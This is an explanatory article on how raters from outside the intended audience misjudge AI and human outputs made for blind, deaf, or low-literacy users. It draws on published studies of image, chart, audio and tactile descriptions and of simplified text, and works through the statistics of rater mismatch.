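# When evaluators outside the target population misjudge AI outputs designed for that population

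## What does it mean to evaluate AI output from outside its intended audience?

Developers of AI systems commonly evaluate outputs by asking people to rate them. Many outputs are meant for a particular group: image descriptions for blind people, simplified news for language learners, medical summaries for parents. The raters often come from outside that group, and they may praise what the users find useless or mark down what the users need. Developers also use ratings to choose between systems and to train new ones, so errors in the ratings affect both.

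*Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which sighted workers and blind or low-vision (BLV) people rated the same image descriptions. The paper introduces the study with a photograph of a park that has a gazebo in the centre and a sculpture on a pedestal in front of it. Suppose an AI system describes the photograph as a hexagonal gazebo with a domed roof. A hypothetical sighted worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments, looks at the photograph, finds the description accurate and gives it four out of five. A hypothetical blind reader comes across the same description in an encyclopedia article about sculpture, where her screen reader (software that reads a page aloud) speaks it in place of the picture, and she learns nothing about the sculpture.

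The blind reader belongs to the target population, the people who will use the output and for whom it was made. The sighted worker is an outside evaluator, or outsider, meaning someone who rates an output without belonging to its target population. He is also a crowdworker, a person who finds short paid rating or writing tasks through an online platform. Not every crowdworker is an outsider, since a blind crowdworker who rates image descriptions belongs to their target population. Outsiders also include people who are not crowdworkers, such as a sighted professor of special education who rates the same descriptions. The sighted worker would belong to the target population if he were rating recipes.

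Standard ways for raters to judge outputs include rating scales, on which they score one output at a time, say from 1 to 5, and pairwise comparison, in which they see two outputs for the same request and pick one. The two outputs and the recorded choice form a preference pair. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 recent language-technology papers in which people judged longer generated texts and found pairwise comparison in 22% of them, about as often as either of the two common kinds of rating scale. Developers also use preference pairs to train a reward model, which learns to score outputs as the raters would, and then use its scores to train another model.

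A blind reader who reports that a description helped her gives a first-party label, a judgment by the person concerned. A sighted worker who says that it would help a blind reader gives a third-party label, a judgment on someone else's behalf. Both labels are opinions about the output, while an outcome test measures what a user can do or understand with it.

### Mismatch, random error and disagreement among users

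Suppose ten sighted workers give the gazebo description an average of 4.1, and blind readers would have given it 2.5. To see where the gap might come from, it helps to write a single outsider's rating as a sum:

rating = users' average + shared gap + personal taste + slip

The slip is random error, such as misreading the question, getting tired or clicking the wrong box. Personal taste is whatever sets this rater apart from other outsiders. Both average out to zero across many raters, so they affect the average score less as raters are added. If together they have a standard deviation of 1 point, they typically shift the average of four independent raters by 0.5 points and the average of a hundred by 0.1.

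The gap that raters share does not shrink as more of them are added. It comes from rater-population mismatch, a systematic difference between the people who rate an output and the people who use it, in traits that affect the rating. Sight is such a trait because it changes how a person judges whether a description is sufficient. All ten workers can see the photograph, so none of them has to rely on the description alone. A hundred such workers would measure very precisely what sighted people think of the description, but the gap between their view and that of blind readers would be just as large. Sight also lets a person check whether the description is true, so the sighted worker may be the better rater of accuracy.

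Users also disagree among themselves. *On the Ethical Considerations of Text Simplification* (Gooding, 2022) cites evidence that the words a reader finds hard depend on the reader's first language and level, and that dyslexic readers benefited more from a list of synonyms than from a text with the hard word replaced. One user may rate a simplified article 2 and another 5, and both may be right about their own reading. A fair sample of users would show this disagreement, and a developer could respond by building different versions for different readers. Mismatch is a separate problem. It is the distance between the average outsider's rating and the average user's, and it can be large whether or not users agree with each other.

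Agreement statistics, the usual check on rating quality, do not show whether raters misjudged an output because they are outside its intended audience. Mei and colleagues note that low agreement can reflect either a real difference of opinion or unclear instructions. High agreement does not rule out misjudgment either, because raters who all overlook the same missing detail will agree closely.

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly a panel can misjudge the emotions in other people's writing. The study collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked the emotions in their own posts from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Even their majority vote agreed poorly with the writers' own labels, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better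 than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

These were human posts rather than AI outputs, and six raters still leave some random error, so the low kappas do not by themselves prove a mismatch. Comparing raters within the panels gives stronger evidence. Three of the six raters shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Random error should have affected both groups about equally because they were the same size, yet the similar raters had a higher average F1 score (a measure of overlap from 0 to 1), at 0.32 against 0.28. The difference is statistically reliable but small. Averaged over the emotions, even the similar raters identified less than a third of what the authors had marked, so demographic similarity is a weak substitute for asking the person.

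### How raters come to be outsiders

Few researchers deliberately choose evaluators from outside the target population, but crowd platforms, which are quick and cheap, are hard for some target populations to use. In *The Crowd Work Accessibility Problem*, Swaminathan, Hara and Bigham (2017) ran an automatic checker over 100 surveys on Mechanical Turk. Two met the basic level of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the standard rules for making web pages usable by disabled people. In 95, form fields lacked the labels that screen readers use to identify them, so a blind worker might find a menu without being able to tell what it was for. The researchers also checked a dozen transcription tasks by hand. One asked workers to transcribe audio, which blind people can do, but gave all its instructions in an image with no text alternative.

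A failed check does not always make a task impossible, and those surveys are nearly ten years old, but later evidence points the same way. Uzor and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,000 workers for *Investigating the accessibility of crowdwork tasks on Mechanical Turk* and found that time limits and layout often don't accommodate disabled people. Prolific, which runs another large platform, promises in its *Accessibility statement* to follow a newer version of the guidelines "wherever possible" and concedes that some components may fall short.

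Disabled people do work on these platforms. *Accessible Crowdwork?*, which draws on interviews and a survey of 631 adults with disabilities, documents their participation and describes workflows that unintentionally exclude some of them and can damage their reputations as workers. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *Understanding the Microtask Crowdsourcing Experience for Workers with Disabilities*, found that 181 of 1,097 Mechanical Turk respondents reported a disability. Only 25 respondents, or 2.3% of the sample, had difficulty seeing even with glasses or contact lenses, and that group includes people who are far from blind. The papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed most often used three raters. A panel of three drawn at random from Rechkemmer and Yin's respondents would include nobody with such difficulty about 93% of the time.

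Researchers who want blind raters have to seek them out. Kreiss and colleagues recruited 79 sighted people through Mechanical Turk and 16 blind and low-vision people through email lists, and attributed the difference to the slow, targeted recruitment that a small population requires. *Designing Conversational Multimodal 3D Printed Models with People who are Blind* (2023) describes a user study with seven blind participants and gives 6 to 12 as the usual number in this field.

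The best argument for using outsiders is that small panels of users give imprecise averages. Suppose individual ratings of one output vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average of seven users is then typically off by 0.38, and the average of 70 crowdworkers by 0.12 plus any gap from users' ratings that the crowdworkers share. The crowd gives the better estimate if that gap is 0.15, but the seven users do once it passes about 0.36. Averaging over hundreds of outputs favours the users further, because random errors cancel out while a gap in a consistent direction remains. Whether outsiders are good enough therefore depends on the size of the gap, which nobody can measure from outsiders' ratings alone.

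Children are hard to recruit as evaluators, partly for legal reasons. Research with minors ordinarily needs a parent's permission and an ethics board's approval, and the big crowd platforms register only adults. Gooding looked at four text-simplification papers from 2021, all of which listed children and non-native speakers among the beneficiaries. Two relied on automatic scores alone, and the other two also used human workers, three in one and five in the other. Researchers in the field did not routinely report who those workers were.

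Specialists are expensive. Rechkemmer and Yin paid 85 cents for a survey of about four minutes, or roughly $12 an hour. By contrast, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Who Annotates in NLP?* that twelve academics labelling 41 papers in their own field cost €6,300 in staff time, about €150 a paper. A developer whose product serves lawyers or surgeons faces similar prices for every round of testing. *SPHERE* (2025), which proposes a checklist for evaluating systems that people work with, reviewed 13 language-technology papers with user evaluations and found that three had recruited experts in the relevant domain.

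### The usual stand-ins

Crowdworkers are no longer the typical human raters. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used an AI model, checked against human labels, to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. Crowdworkers' share of these tasks fell from 47% in 2018–2021 to 25% in 2022–2025. Just over half now go to another named group, such as students, experts, hired assistants or colleagues, and the papers' own authors do about a tenth. The label "expert" covers both users, such as a doctor who rates a tool for doctors, and professional stand-ins, such as a doctor who rates a leaflet for patients.

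Carers, parents and support staff also answer on behalf of users. *What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?* (2021) reviews 477 user-study papers from two leading conferences and finds such proxies in 38. In 32 of those, the proxies took part alongside disabled people. Most papers that used proxies gave no reason. The rest used them to spare participants effort or to get round communication difficulties, as when staff named the favourite interests of people who had trouble speaking.

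Engineers who build assistive devices often don't consult the people who will use them. Ahmadi, Lewis and Sukhai (2024), in *Reporting Risks in AI-based Assistive Technology Research*, sampled 100 papers from 2017 to 2022 that proposed AI tools for people with visual impairments. People tried the tool in 27 of the papers, and only 16 of those included anyone with a visual impairment. Some of the other 11 used blindfolded sighted people. Ahmadi and colleagues reject this practice because a blindfold is temporary, imitates only one kind of sight loss and reproduces none of its long-term effects. Newer work looks similar. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026) compares 22 navigation systems, of which only five were tested with participants confirmed to be blind or have low vision. Those participants made up 58 of the 82 people in the five tests.

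The newest stand-in is the AI judge, a language or vision-language model that rates output in place of a person. Half of the papers that Mei and colleagues read used one. An AI judge cannot lose its sight and has no first language, so it is an outsider to every human population, but it does not always judge worse than people do. On the posts that Li and colleagues collected, five AI models averaged an F1 score of 0.40, higher than both groups of human raters.

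Readers often cannot find out who stood in for the intended audience. Mei and colleagues found that 29% of papers gave no demographic information about their raters and 65% did not mention a recruitment platform, although some of the latter presumably recruited without one. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that 7% of tasks from 2022–2025 reported the raters' ages and 74% reported nothing about their command of the language. Papers that evaluate models disclose less than papers that build datasets. Missing details do not prove that the raters were outsiders, but they leave readers unable to check. Even complete reporting in this audit's categories would not settle whether the raters represented the audience of a product meant for disabled people, because the categories include age, gender, education and political orientation but not disability.

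### How high agreement can hide a reversal

Researchers who have ratings from both outsiders and users usually correlate them. A small calculation shows that a high correlation does not justify continuing to rely on outsiders, although it appears to.

Two systems, A and B, each produce half of a large set of outputs. Output quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the two systems are equally good on average. Outsiders and users both see quality correctly and make no random errors, but each group slightly prefers one system's style. Outsiders add 0.15 to their ratings of A's outputs and subtract 0.15 from their ratings of B's, while users do the reverse.

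Each group's ratings then have a variance of 1 + 0.15², or 1.0225. The covariance between the groups is 1 − 0.15², or 0.9775, because they share the differences in quality and have opposite leanings. The correlation is 0.9775 / 1.0225, or about 0.96, even though the outsiders put A ahead by 0.30 points and the users put B ahead by the same amount.

The correlation is high because most of the variation is between good and bad outputs, on which everyone agrees, and very little is between the systems. A researcher could raise it further by adding very bad outputs to the test set. If the spread in quality doubles to 2, the correlation rises to 0.99 and the two groups still rank the systems in opposite order. A significance test would not reveal the problem either. With 200 outputs per system and the original spread, the outsiders' preference for A is three standard errors from zero, which most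 journals would accept as solid evidence.

The reversal happens only when the two systems are close in quality. If A's outputs were better than B's by more than 0.30 points on average, the users' leaning could not outweigh the difference, and both groups would rank A first. Outsiders with these leanings can therefore tell a good system from a poor one, but they misjudge the systems when a developer is choosing which of two decent candidates to release.

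## How far do sighted and hearing raters agree with blind and deaf users?

Measuring the gap between outsiders and users requires a study in which both groups judge the same outputs on the same questions. Kreiss and colleagues ran such a study on image descriptions. They placed each of 18 images in three Wikipedia articles. For example, a photograph of a church appeared in the articles on building materials, roofs and the Christian cross. Sighted crowdworkers, not an AI system, then wrote 272 descriptions for readers who could not see the images.

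Sighted and BLV raters read the descriptions inside the articles and rated, on five-point scales, how good each description was overall, how well it helped them imagine the image, how well it captured relevant information, how much irrelevant information it added, and how well the image seemed to fit the article. A higher score always meant a better description, so a high score for irrelevance meant little irrelevant information. After excluding people who rushed or failed a reading check, the study had 59 sighted raters. The 16 BLV raters judged 68 of the descriptions, with four raters per description. One had low vision, and the others were totally blind, nearly blind or able to perceive only light.

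The groups agreed moderately. Kreiss and colleagues found that their average ratings correlated at about 0.5 for overall quality, imaginability and irrelevance, and above 0.6 for relevance. To see what such a correlation means for a developer, take two descriptions at random and ask which one each group rates higher. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, both groups pick the same description with probability

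1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. At r = 0.5 this comes to two times in three, and a coin toss would manage one in two. A developer who chose by the sighted panel's averages would go against the BLV panel a third of the time.

Some of that disagreement is random error, because four people give only a rough average. Suppose individual ratings of one description have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the descriptions' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.7. The average of four ratings then has a variance of 0.49 + 0.25, and only the 0.49, or 66%, reflects real differences between descriptions. Even if two groups' true averages agreed perfectly, panels of four from each would show a correlation of only 0.66. An observed correlation of 0.5 would correspond to an underlying correlation of about 0.75, and the groups would then agree on 77% of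 pairs. If the descriptions differed more in quality, random error would explain less of the disagreement.

A correlation also doesn't measure whether one group gives higher scores than the other. If sighted raters had scored every description one point higher than BLV raters, the correlation would be the same as if their scores had matched. But a developer who released only descriptions that sighted raters gave an average of 4 or more would release some that BLV raters gave a 3.

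### Hiding the image from sighted raters

Sighted raters in this study scored each description twice. They first read the article and the description without the image, which gave them the same information as a BLV reader. They then saw the image and could change their answers. Their ratings of overall quality, relevance and irrelevance correlated only slightly better with BLV ratings before they saw the image, by about 0.02, which suggests that seeing it explains little of the disagreement.

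Hiding the image, perhaps the simplest fix, had very little effect in this study. The design may understate the effect, since raters could see their first answers while giving their second and may have stuck to them. No one in the study saw the image from the start, as crowdworkers in ordinary rating jobs do.

The image affected agreement more on the question about fit. The two groups' ratings correlated at 0.82 before it appeared, the highest figure in the study, and at 0.67 afterwards. By then, sighted raters could judge the photograph itself, while BLV raters still had only its description.

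### Relevance, imaginability and length

Kreiss and colleagues also used a regression to estimate how much the overall rating changed with each factor while the others stayed fixed. For BLV raters, the coefficients were 0.42 for imaginability and 0.44 for relevance, so the two counted about equally. A description that helps a reader picture the gazebo clearly can still score poorly in an article about sculpture.

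Relevance predicted the sighted raters' overall scores as well, so they evidently took the article into account when they were shown it. In most crowdsourced ratings of image descriptions, raters see the image without the article or web page around it, so they cannot judge whether the description is relevant to that context. Agreement with BLV users could well be lower in those conditions than it was in this study.

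BLV raters gave longer descriptions higher scores for overall quality, imaginability and relevance, while sighted raters' scores on the same questions showed no significant correlation with length. Length alone accounted for about 15% of the variation in BLV raters' scores (a correlation of 0.39). Both groups thought that longer descriptions contained more irrelevant material, with correlations of −0.47 for sighted raters and −0.28 for BLV raters. BLV raters apparently thought the longer descriptions were worth the extra irrelevant material.

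They thought so even though long descriptions take them longer to get through than sighted readers, who can skim one in a few seconds. A screen reader speaking 180 words a minute would need half a minute to read the longest of the 272 descriptions, which had 541 characters, or about 90 words.

With 68 descriptions, a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to be statistically significant, so sighted raters may share a weak form of the same preference. The difference between −0.47 and −0.28 could be chance. The evidence that BLV users prefer longer descriptions is stronger, and that preference could reverse a close comparison between two systems. Suppose one system writes 15 words per image and another writes 40, and both are accurate. Sighted raters might rate them equally, and a developer who followed popular web guidelines, which often recommend short descriptions, would release the system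 that BLV users like less.

*Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024) studies answers to questions that blind people ask about their photographs. In a preliminary survey, eight blind and low vision (BLV) people preferred long answers by expert describers to short ones by crowdworkers. In the main study, 20 BLV and 20 sighted people ranked long answers from two AI models and from experts. BLV participants rated every kind of answer as highly plausible, at 0.84 out of 1 on average, and extensive detail made some answers seem more correct to them. This is a reason for caution about the preference for long answers, since BLV people might rate one highly even when it contains a mistake that misleads them.

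### What blind and sighted readers want from a chart

Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021), in *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, found a sharper split over chart descriptions. They first collected 2,147 sentences about charts, mostly from crowdworkers, and sorted them into four levels by the kind of information each gave. The examples below are all about one chart comparing men's and women's life expectancy in richer and poorer countries.

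| Level | Content | Example | Sighted readers | Blind readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How the chart is built | The chart is a scatter plot, and both axes run from 40 to 90 years. | Among the least useful | Among the least useful |
| 2 | Statistics and comparisons | In low-income countries, men live 60 years on average and women 65. | Among the least useful | Among the most useful |
| 3 | Overall patterns | Women live somewhat longer than men, and the poorer countries are more spread out. | Among the most useful | Among the most useful |
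| 4 | Context and explanation | People in poorer countries probably die younger partly because they have less access to health care. | Among the most useful | Among the least useful |

The researchers then chose 15 charts and wrote four descriptions of each, one for each level. Thirty blind and 90 sighted readers ranked the descriptions from least to most useful. Each blind reader ranked the descriptions for all 15 charts and each sighted reader ranked them for five, so each group produced 30 rankings per chart. The rankings did not vary significantly with the type, topic or difficulty of the chart.

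Both groups liked level 3, so a developer who asked sighted people which single kind of content to generate could get an answer that also suits blind readers. But if the developer asked what to add next, sighted readers would choose the explanation over the statistics, and blind readers would choose the opposite.

Readers' comments are consistent with this. Nineteen of the 30 blind readers said emphatically that descriptions should leave out the author's interpretation and context. One wanted information "not peppered with subjective commentary", and another wanted to consider the numbers before reading anyone's analysis. Only four of the 90 sighted readers wanted such content left out, while 37 said that the most useful descriptions told a story, gave a conclusion or offered deeper insight.

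Blind readers agreed with one another less than sighted readers did. Most put level 1 near the bottom, but blind readers still ranked it most useful in 101 of 450 cases (22%), compared with 87 of 450 for sighted readers. Blind readers may have disagreed partly because each description contained only one level. Twelve of them said that the best description would combine several levels, a preference they couldn't express by ranking the levels separately. One explained that the axes and colours are nearly useless by themselves but helpful alongside level 2 or 3.

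These rankings and the results on length show that blind readers do not always want more information. They favoured longer descriptions of photographs but did not want a crowdworker's guess about why people in poor countries die young. They may have objected partly because it was a guess. Crowdworkers wrote the level 4 sentences, and blind readers might rate a demographer's explanation more highly.

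### Did the sighted readers misjudge anything?

The chart study shows that blind and sighted readers want different things, but it does not directly show that sighted readers misjudge what blind readers want. Lundgard and Satyanarayan asked every reader to imagine coming across the chart, for example in an academic paper, and to say which content would be most useful in a text description. They told blind readers that a screen reader could not read the chart. Sighted readers could see the chart, and the researchers did not ask them to choose on a blind person's behalf.

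Sighted readers can read the averages off a chart's axes, so a sentence that repeats them adds little, while an explanation adds information that isn't in the chart. The sighted readers' rankings may have been entirely right for their own needs, but a developer who uses them to decide what to write for blind people is making a mistake. A crowdworker who is shown a chart and asked to rate the "quality" of its description is in much the same position as those readers, because the task doesn't specify whose needs to consider. Kreiss's sighted raters, by contrast, first read a passage about image accessibility, which may be one reason they agreed with BLV raters as well as they did.

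The two groups of chart readers differed in pay and education as well as sight. The sighted readers came from Prolific, earned $10 to $12 an hour and spent about 20 minutes on the task. The researchers recruited the blind readers through friends in the blind community and a call on Twitter, and paid them $50 an hour for about an hour's work. Sixty per cent of the blind readers reported a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, against 40% of the sighted readers, whose most common answer was a high school diploma (42%). Better-educated and better-paid readers might prefer statistics to someone else's opinion whether or not they are blind.

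Education alone does not seem to explain the difference, though. Thirty-six of the sighted readers had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. Even if all four sighted readers who objected to level 4 were among them, only 11% of that group objected, compared with 63% of the blind readers. Sighted and blind readers also rated their own grasp of statistics about equally, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. Recruitment and pay are harder to rule out. Blind people who care enough about accessibility to answer a researcher's call may have firmer views about descriptions than other blind people, and a longer, better-paid session gives them more opportunity to explain those views.

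The image study has a milder version of the same weakness. Its sighted raters earned $6.15 for 20 to 30 minutes, while its BLV raters earned $75 for a session of 1.5 to 2.5 hours that included written comments on every description. Some of the difference between the groups' ratings could come from how carefully each group worked.

An anecdote from outside the laboratory also shows outsiders praising something that its users had little use for. Lundgard and Satyanarayan quote Chancey Fleet, a technology educator, who called Facebook's automatic image descriptions "famously useless in the Blind community" although mainstream outlets had given them glowing reviews. Those systems are now well out of date.

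### Audio description

The image and chart studies both used human-written descriptions. Studies of audio description, the spoken narration of what happens on screen, have presented AI output to both sighted and blind people, but under conditions that make the two groups hard to compare.

*VideoA11y* (2025) uses an AI model, GPT-4V, to rewrite short video captions according to 42 guidelines taken from professional practice. The new descriptions averaged 52 words, while the originals, written by untrained annotators, averaged 20. In separate studies, 150 sighted crowdworkers and 40 blind and low-vision viewers rated the AI descriptions above the originals for descriptiveness, objectivity, accuracy and clarity. The blind and low-vision viewers gave the AI descriptions 8.5 out of 10 for descriptiveness and the originals 5.4, and preferred the AI version in 180 of 200 comparisons.

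The groups rated on different scales, and the BLV viewers heard the descriptions as audio while the sighted crowdworkers read them. Of the 40 BLV viewers, six were completely blind and 34 were legally blind with measurable vision. Both groups still favored the same set of descriptions, as one would expect when one set is far better than the other.

Comparing more closely matched descriptions would better test whether sighted raters can stand in for blind ones. *VideoA11y* includes such a comparison, but no blind or low-vision viewers took part in it. Four accessibility researchers wrote careful descriptions of 47 videos, about as long as the AI's. Sighted crowdworkers rated the AI descriptions higher on average on all four scales, but only the difference in clarity was statistically significant. Seven professional describers preferred the AI's version for 33 of the 47 videos.

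*VideoA11y* nevertheless cites its studies with sighted and BLV users as evidence that the AI descriptions are better than those written by trained people, and so uses the AI descriptions as the correct answers in a benchmark for other models. But the BLV users' responses showed only that the AI did better than untrained annotators. The evidence that it did better than trained describers comes from sighted crowdworkers and professionals, and outsiders' preferences are least reliable as a guide to BLV users' preferences in close comparisons like this one.

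*Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (Venugopalan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to supplying the missing evidence. It studied inline audio description, which has to fit into the pauses in a video's soundtrack. The dataset contains 433 YouTube videos with professional descriptions, each written by a sighted and a blind writer working together. Seven blind or low-vision people who regularly watch YouTube each compared the professional version with an AI version for four videos, without knowing which was which. They preferred the professional version in 15 of the 28 comparisons, one more than expected by chance. They rated it significantly higher for satisfaction and accuracy, but rated the two versions nearly the same for overall quality, clarity and objectivity.

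Individual preferences depended on the video. Several participants liked the AI's denser detail in travel and action clips but the professionals' concise style in vlogs with a lot of talk. With seven people and 28 comparisons, the study could easily have missed a moderate overall preference in either direction.

Eight sighted raters separately judged descriptions of 42 videos. They rated the same AI system close to the professionals on accuracy and timing but worse on audio problems such as talking over speech. It is unknown whether they would have agreed with the BLV participants, because the two groups did different tasks. The sighted raters answered 11 questions about descriptions from several models, while the BLV participants compared two versions and answered a different set of eight questions. Venugopalan and colleagues treat the groups as complementary, with sighted raters checking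 the narration against the picture and BLV participants judging whether it works without the picture.

The more seconds a description overlapped with speech, the lower the sighted raters scored its audio (a correlation of −0.47). The corresponding correlation for BLV participants was 0.13, but they never heard an overlap, because the video player in their study cut off each description as soon as someone spoke. The difference is therefore not evidence that blind listeners mind overlap less. In an earlier pilot, BLV viewers had named narration over speech as one of the problems that hurt their experience most.

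Comparing each group's ratings with the same AI judge's scores also can't replace a paired comparison of the two groups. The judge's clarity scores correlated at 0.45 with the sighted ratings and at 0.39 with the BLV ratings. Even if both groups had rated the same descriptions and produced these figures, their ratings could have correlated with each other at anything from about −0.65 to almost 1, because the judge's scores leave most of the variation in both sets unexplained.

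### Tactile graphics

Tactile graphics are pictures made of raised lines and textures that blind people read with their fingers. In *TactileNet*, Khan, Choubineh and colleagues (2025) trained image generators to draw them and had tactile design specialists rate the results. The specialists looked at a photograph and a tactile drawing side by side and judged whether they matched, whether the drawing met accessibility guidelines and how much editing it needed.

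Khan, Akkasi and Komeili (2026), in *TactileEval*, moved the evaluation to Mechanical Turk because they saw needing an expert for every new round as a bottleneck. They turned the specialists' comments and the standards of the Braille Authority of North America into plain-language checklists. For each pair of pictures, seven workers compared a photograph with a drawing on a screen, with nothing to touch, and ticked the faults they found, such as a missing leg, a cluttered background or a broken outline. The paper does not report the workers' eyesight, but they must have been able to see to do this task.

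Sighted workers can judge some faults on a blind reader's behalf, such as a horse with three legs. They are less able to judge whether neighbouring textures feel different under a fingertip, because two patterns that contrast clearly on a screen could feel alike once embossed. The workers also disagreed more about texture than about other faults, so the researchers lowered the threshold for recording a texture fault to three votes out of seven.

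Khan and colleagues used the votes to train a classifier, which matched the workers' judgments on new examples 86% of the time. They then had an image-editing model repair the faults the classifier flagged. In 14 of 15 test cases, the classifier rated the repaired drawing as less faulty than the original. No blind people or tactile specialists evaluated the repairs, and Khan and colleagues call a study with blind and visually impaired participants essential.

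This evidence gives no estimate of agreement between sighted and blind raters because it includes no blind raters. The 86% measures how well the classifier reproduces the judgments of sighted crowdworkers. If those workers systematically approve textures that fingers cannot tell apart, the classifier will approve them too, and higher accuracy would only mean that it matches the workers' errors more closely. To measure the gap, researchers would have to emboss a set of the drawings and ask blind readers to identify the objects by touch.

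### Captions, sign language and synthetic speech

None of these studies compared hearing raters with deaf ones, and their figures do not apply to captions or generated sign language. The reasons to expect a gap between the two groups are similar, but its size could be quite different.

A hearing person who rates captions with the sound on already knows what the speaker said. If the caption reads "you can take this with alcohol" and the speaker said "can't", the hearing rater may mentally correct the error, or may count it as one wrong word in a long transcript. A deaf viewer who relies on the caption gets the opposite of the medical advice. A rater who heard an off-screen knock at the door may also not notice that the captions leave it out. Turning the sound off would put hearing raters in a position more like that of deaf viewers, but hiding the image from sighted raters made very little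 difference in the image study, so researchers would need to test whether muting works any better. Hearing raters can check captions against the speech, which is a clear advantage.

A study that simply compared "hearing" with "deaf" raters of generated sign language would mix hearing people who sign with those who do not. Non-signers can judge whether an animated signer moves smoothly and looks pleasant, but not whether the signing makes sense. Sign languages express part of their grammar through the face, so a graceful animation with a blank expression could look fine to a non-signer and be hard for a deaf signer to follow. Hearing interpreters can judge the meaning. However, they often learned to sign as adults, and they usually also know the spoken language, which may help them guess what a clumsy translation was supposed to say.

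Many experienced screen-reader users set synthetic speech much faster than ordinary conversation. Venugopalan and colleagues fixed the narration in their automatic timing measures at 1.2 times the normal rate and left other rates for later work, noting that the measured overlap depends on the rate. The average description in their dataset has 17 words, which take 6.8 seconds at a normal rate of 150 words a minute, 5.7 seconds at 1.2 times that rate, and 3.4 seconds at double the rate. If the pause in the soundtrack is four seconds long, the description fits at double the rate but runs into the dialogue at the two slower rates.

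A rater who listens at conversational speed would mark that description down for overlapping with speech, while a blind viewer whose player allowed double speed would hear no overlap. Listening speed could also skew ratings of the voice itself. A rater unused to fast speech may choose the voice that sounds most human at a normal pace, but a regular screen-reader user needs one whose words stay distinct at two or three times that pace.

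## Can fluent readers judge what is easy for language learners and people with reading difficulties?

Text simplification systems rewrite a passage so that more people can follow it. Gooding gives the example of a news story in which a human editor simplified one long sentence about philatelists who object to pop celebrities on postage stamps. The editor explained that philatelists are stamp collectors, changed "celebrities" to "stars" and split the sentence into three. Readers who don't know the word "philatelist" need the explanation to tell who is complaining, but a fluent reader who knows it gains nothing from the explanation and may find the short sentences choppy.

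Researchers usually ask people to rate simplified text for simplicity, fluency (whether it is grammatical and reads naturally) and adequacy (whether it keeps the original meaning). Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities*, report that most raters are crowdworkers or other people without disabilities. The main audiences for simplified text are people with intellectual disabilities or dementia, people deaf since early childhood, and non-native readers. Stodden (2021), in *When the Scale is Unclear*, found that researchers use a variety of rating scales and definitions, with no agreed best practice. Gooding notes that in most papers, researchers let raters apply their own idea of "simpler".

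Fluent raters are well placed to judge adequacy, because only someone who understands the original can notice that the simplified version has dropped a warning. Gooding cites a 2019 study in which fully automatic systems left out 30% of the critical information in clinical texts, and a patient who read only the simplified version would not have known. Simplicity is harder for fluent raters to judge, because someone who had no trouble with the original has little basis for telling whether the simplified version would help a person who did.

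Researchers can avoid guessing what the intended readers find easy by giving those readers comprehension questions or timing them as they read. Agrawal and Carpuat, in *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, criticise the usual ratings for ignoring how people understand the output, and test reading comprehension instead. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) describes rigorous comprehension studies, particularly randomised ones, as less common than other evaluations of simplified text.

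### The same test for two groups of readers

Säuberli and colleagues gave the same test to 18 people with intellectual disabilities, from an educational programme in Austria, and 18 people without, mostly current or former students. They used 12 German texts on varied topics, each in three versions: the original, a simplification by trained experts, and a simplification by mBART, a language model the researchers had trained on other examples of the experts' work. The experts wrote for level A2, the second-lowest on the European scale of language ability.

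Each participant read all 12 texts on a tablet over three sessions, seeing only one version of each text. After each text, they rated its difficulty on a five-point scale marked with words, colours and faces. The text then reappeared with four multiple-choice questions, and the app recorded how long they took to read and to answer.

The people with intellectual disabilities answered 47.5% of the questions correctly and the students 92.8%. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25%. If people guessed at random when they didn't know the answer, the first group knew about 30% of the answers and the students about 90%.

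To isolate the effect of the version, the researchers fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

log-odds of a correct answer = average + reader's ability − question's difficulty − version's difficulty

The researchers fitted the model separately for each group, so a version could be hard for one group and easy for the other, and they used similar models for the ratings and times. They assumed that the experts' versions were easier than the originals, because the experts had followed guidelines that target readers had helped to check, and they judged each measure by whether it detected that difference.

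| Measure | People with intellectual disabilities | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension questions | Original hardest, expert version easiest, with small differences | Expert version easiest, automatic version slightly harder than the original |
| Difficulty ratings | Small differences, with the automatic version slightly easier than the original | Expert version much easier, automatic version about the same as the original |
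| Time to answer | Slightly shorter for the expert version, no difference between the other two | Longest for the automatic version |
| Reading speed | Fastest for the original, probably because people skipped it | Slowest for the automatic version, no clear difference between the other two |

Comprehension questions worked best for the people with intellectual disabilities, and difficulty ratings worst. Säuberli and colleagues suggest that the group was too varied for its ratings to agree, and that a reader who has lost interest may rate at random. Random answers to comprehension questions at least produce a predictable score. Among the students, every measure except reading speed distinguished the experts' versions from the originals.

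Reading speed could have misled an analyst about how easy the texts were. The people with intellectual disabilities read faster than the students, averaging 203 words a minute compared with 168, but they got half the questions wrong. Some participants' recorded speeds were thousands of words a minute, which means that they had skimmed or skipped the text.

The groups also disagreed about the automatic system. The students found its output no easier than the originals by any measure, so a developer who tested it only on them would probably have scrapped it. The people with intellectual disabilities rated the output slightly easier than the originals, and their answers to the questions also placed it between the original and expert versions. This is weak evidence from small groups. Two thirds of the people with intellectual disabilities read simplified texts at least once a month, compared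 with a third of the students, so the style of the output may have suited them better.

The students rated how hard they themselves found the texts. The results therefore show how much their experience differed from that of the intended readers, but not how well they could have predicted what those readers would find hard.

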